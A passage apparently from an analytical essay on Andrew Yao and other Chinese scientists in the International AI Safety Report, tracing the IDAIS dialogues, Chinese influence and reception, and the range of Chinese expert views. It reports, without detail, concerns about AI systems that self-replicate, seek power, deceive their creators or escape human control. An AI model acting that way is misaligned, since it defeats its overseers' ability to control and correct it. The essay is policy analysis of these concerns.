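Most of the Chinese participants had already worked with Bengio in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which he, Yao, Zhang and Russell started in October 2023. The first meeting was near Oxford, and four more followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Zeng signed the statements from the first three. Zhipu.ai's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and its chief scientist signed the Venice one that September. Every Chinese participant except Ng had a direct link to IDAIS by the time the January 2025 report came out.

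Participants in the dialogues recommend policies, which the report does not do. In Beijing, they proposed a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. They then presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials. In Venice, they called for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies.

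Yao took equally firm positions in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others for *Science* in May 2024. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council, also co-wrote it. They warned that advanced AI could cause "an irreversible loss of human control". They wanted technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems and halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

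The interim report could not have recommended any of these proposals, because its rules required neutrality on policy. It also had to describe the views of researchers who thought such fears implausible, while the *Science* paper needed agreement only from the people who chose to sign it. Yao's name is on both, but only the paper shows which policies he supported.

### Yao's views on AI risk

Yao has stated his concerns most strongly in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was no question about it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks.

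A year later, Yao gave a more technical reason for worry. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview in which he said that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, lacked theoretical guarantees. For example, a computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but nobody can prove that a chatbot will never help someone make a weapon. This objection comes naturally to Yao, who spent his career proving what computation can and cannot do.

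In the same interview, Yao said people everywhere could enjoy better lives if governments and developers managed safety well. His 2024 warning was also conditional, describing what would happen if people did nothing.

The latest statement Yao signed came from the London dialogue of April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its main forecast was that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on leading models and improve their ability to test those models. Because a group drafted the statement over three days, it is weaker evidence of what Yao himself emphasises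 than his speech or interview.

Yao's views were much closer to the report's on cyberattacks than on loss of control. Like the full report, the official Chinese summary, *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), presents expert opinion on loss of control as divided, with views ranging from unlikely to likely. Yao's speech belongs at the worried end of that range, so a Chinese reader who took the summary for his opinion would think him much less alarmed than he is.

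### Chinese influence on the text

Zeng said that the interim report had incorporated his major suggestions, which is the most direct evidence that a Chinese participant changed the report. He did not say what the suggestions were. Yao has made no similar claim. Singer and colleagues go too far when they write that Chinese scientists partly "oversaw" the report, because advisers could comment but Bengio made the final decisions.

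The report drew on Chinese research, but this does not by itself show that Yao influenced it, since it was the writers' job to search the scientific literature. For example, Bengio's late note to the January 2025 report used DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the cost of step-by-step reasoning could fall. R1 had shaken financial markets around the world, so the writers did not need an adviser in Beijing to tell them about it.

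The treatment of open-weight models is a better test, because Fu Ying, a prominent Chinese participant in these debates, disagreed with Bengio about them. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, argued in February 2025 that open models might be easier to misuse but that their transparency also helped people find problems. Bengio had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. The January 2025 report includes both considerations. However, it came out two weeks before Fu's article, and many Western researchers make the same argument for openness, so including that argument is not evidence of Chinese influence.

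Ng is the most plausible source of specifically Chinese material. She helped write all three reports, and her employer, Concordia AI, monitors safety research in China for foreign readers. Concordia published a review of that research in 2023, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees at the Bletchley summit. The secretariat also thanked Concordia for its support and comments on the January 2025 report. Ng and Concordia gave the writers access to Chinese work they might otherwise have missed, though nobody has publicly traced a particular passage to it.

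### The report's readers in China

The Chinese summary made the main findings available to people who do not read English, but it made little use of Yao's fame. Zeng's and Ng's names appear in Chinese characters, while Yao's and Zhang's are in Latin letters, so a reader searching the document for 姚期智, Yao's Chinese name, would not find him. Although this was probably an oversight in the translation, it suggests that nobody was relying on his name to attract Chinese readers.

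Fu Ying, a well-connected former official, had received the report within two weeks of its publication. She and Bengio spoke on the same panel in Paris on 10 February 2025. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she jokingly thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and she had not finished it. She presumably had a fuller translation than the official summary, which is much shorter.

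In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a notice from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Liu and Yuan (2026) introduced the second full report and linked to an article on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The state-owned newspaper China Daily also covered the report in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), but that English-language article is about a seminar in Washington and says little about what scientists in China thought.

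In May 2026, shortly before a planned visit to China by President Trump, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian made fuller use of the findings in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao 2026). She cited the report's concerns about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and added that when two governments distrust each other, one may mistake an AI malfunction or an incident caused by somebody else for a deliberate attack. She therefore wanted China and the United States to communicate about major AI incidents and discuss safety testing. To support the report's authority, Xiao mentioned Bengio, his Turing Award and the more than 100 experts involved. She did not mention Yao, although he works at her university and has won the same award.

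Chinese leaders have also discussed loss of control, but this is poor evidence that the report influenced them. MIRI quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The quoted passage does not mention the report, and China's science ministry had used almost the same words in its ethical norms in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit.

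### Did Yao's standing help?

Yao's position in China may have given the report credibility there. He is the country's only Turing Award winner, Xi has publicly praised him, and his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua has trained the founders of leading AI companies. Singer and colleagues also explain that Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to the government and advise senior leaders. An official who distrusted a report run by the UK might take it more seriously after seeing Yao among the advisers.

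Yao's participation plausibly connected the report to Chinese scientific opinion, but the evidence for this comes mainly from a different organisation. Yao, Zeng, Xue and Fu were among the figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The association launched with Chinese government support at the Paris summit in February 2025, less than two weeks after the January 2025 report came out. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits Yao with lending scientific credibility to the association, not to Bengio's report. Officials could get Yao's judgement on AI risk through the association or from his meetings with them through IDAIS.

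Yao's participation also could not overcome China's traditional preference for discussing AI governance at the UN. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the UK had designed the report with a limited set of stakeholders while the UN was preparing its own process. A Chinese official could respect Yao and still consider the UN a more legitimate place for such an assessment.

### Whether the participants represented Chinese researchers

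Yao, Zhang and Zeng were already unusually concerned about AI risk when they joined the report. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Xue, Tse, Bengio and Russell on one steering committee, and both lead writers had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Repeated contact can build trust between Chinese and Western scientists, but five statements from overlapping groups are not independent samples of Chinese opinion. Singer and colleagues judge that the safety association represents a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which remains focused on development and competitiveness.

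Even scientists who talk often about safety disagree with Yao on important points. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of these scientists. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later argued for faster work on defences, saying that the right response to a sharper spear was a stronger shield. He has consistently expected human-level AI in about 2045, while Yao thinks it is coming sooner than people anticipated.

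Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capabilities to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because equal progress would appear on a graph as a 45-degree line. His laboratory does some of China's best work testing models for dangerous abilities.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and a colleague of Yao's at Tsinghua, has put more weight on present harms. In 2022, he dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons but considered fraud with faked images and voices already a serious problem. He said humans had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Part of his disagreement with the report is over what "loss of control" means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, where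 it generally means any failure to keep control. A chatbot that its developers cannot reliably steer would fit that meaning but not the report's much narrower definition.

The essay chose these three because they were among the most vocal on safety, so they do not represent all Chinese researchers either. Its argument for taking their statements seriously also applies to Yao. Chinese experts avoid contradicting Communist Party policy, and some may speak about safety to gain international prestige, but many of these warnings were given in Chinese at events for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners.

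Experts who did not work on the report have also expressed concern. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's top leaders on AI in April 2025, warned that a system able to improve itself repeatedly could escape control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior legal scholar argued that the central government should have the authority to pause AI systems that pose existential risks.

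No survey of Chinese AI researchers has come to light that would show how common such concern is. The nearest substitute is a study by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, for which they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. They also ranked AI as the least likely of several possible threats to human existence, although most thought China and the United States needed to cooperate to develop it safely. Students may know less about the technology than researchers do, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still fear a small chance of disaster. But the results give no reason to assume that Yao's alarm is typical even at his own university.
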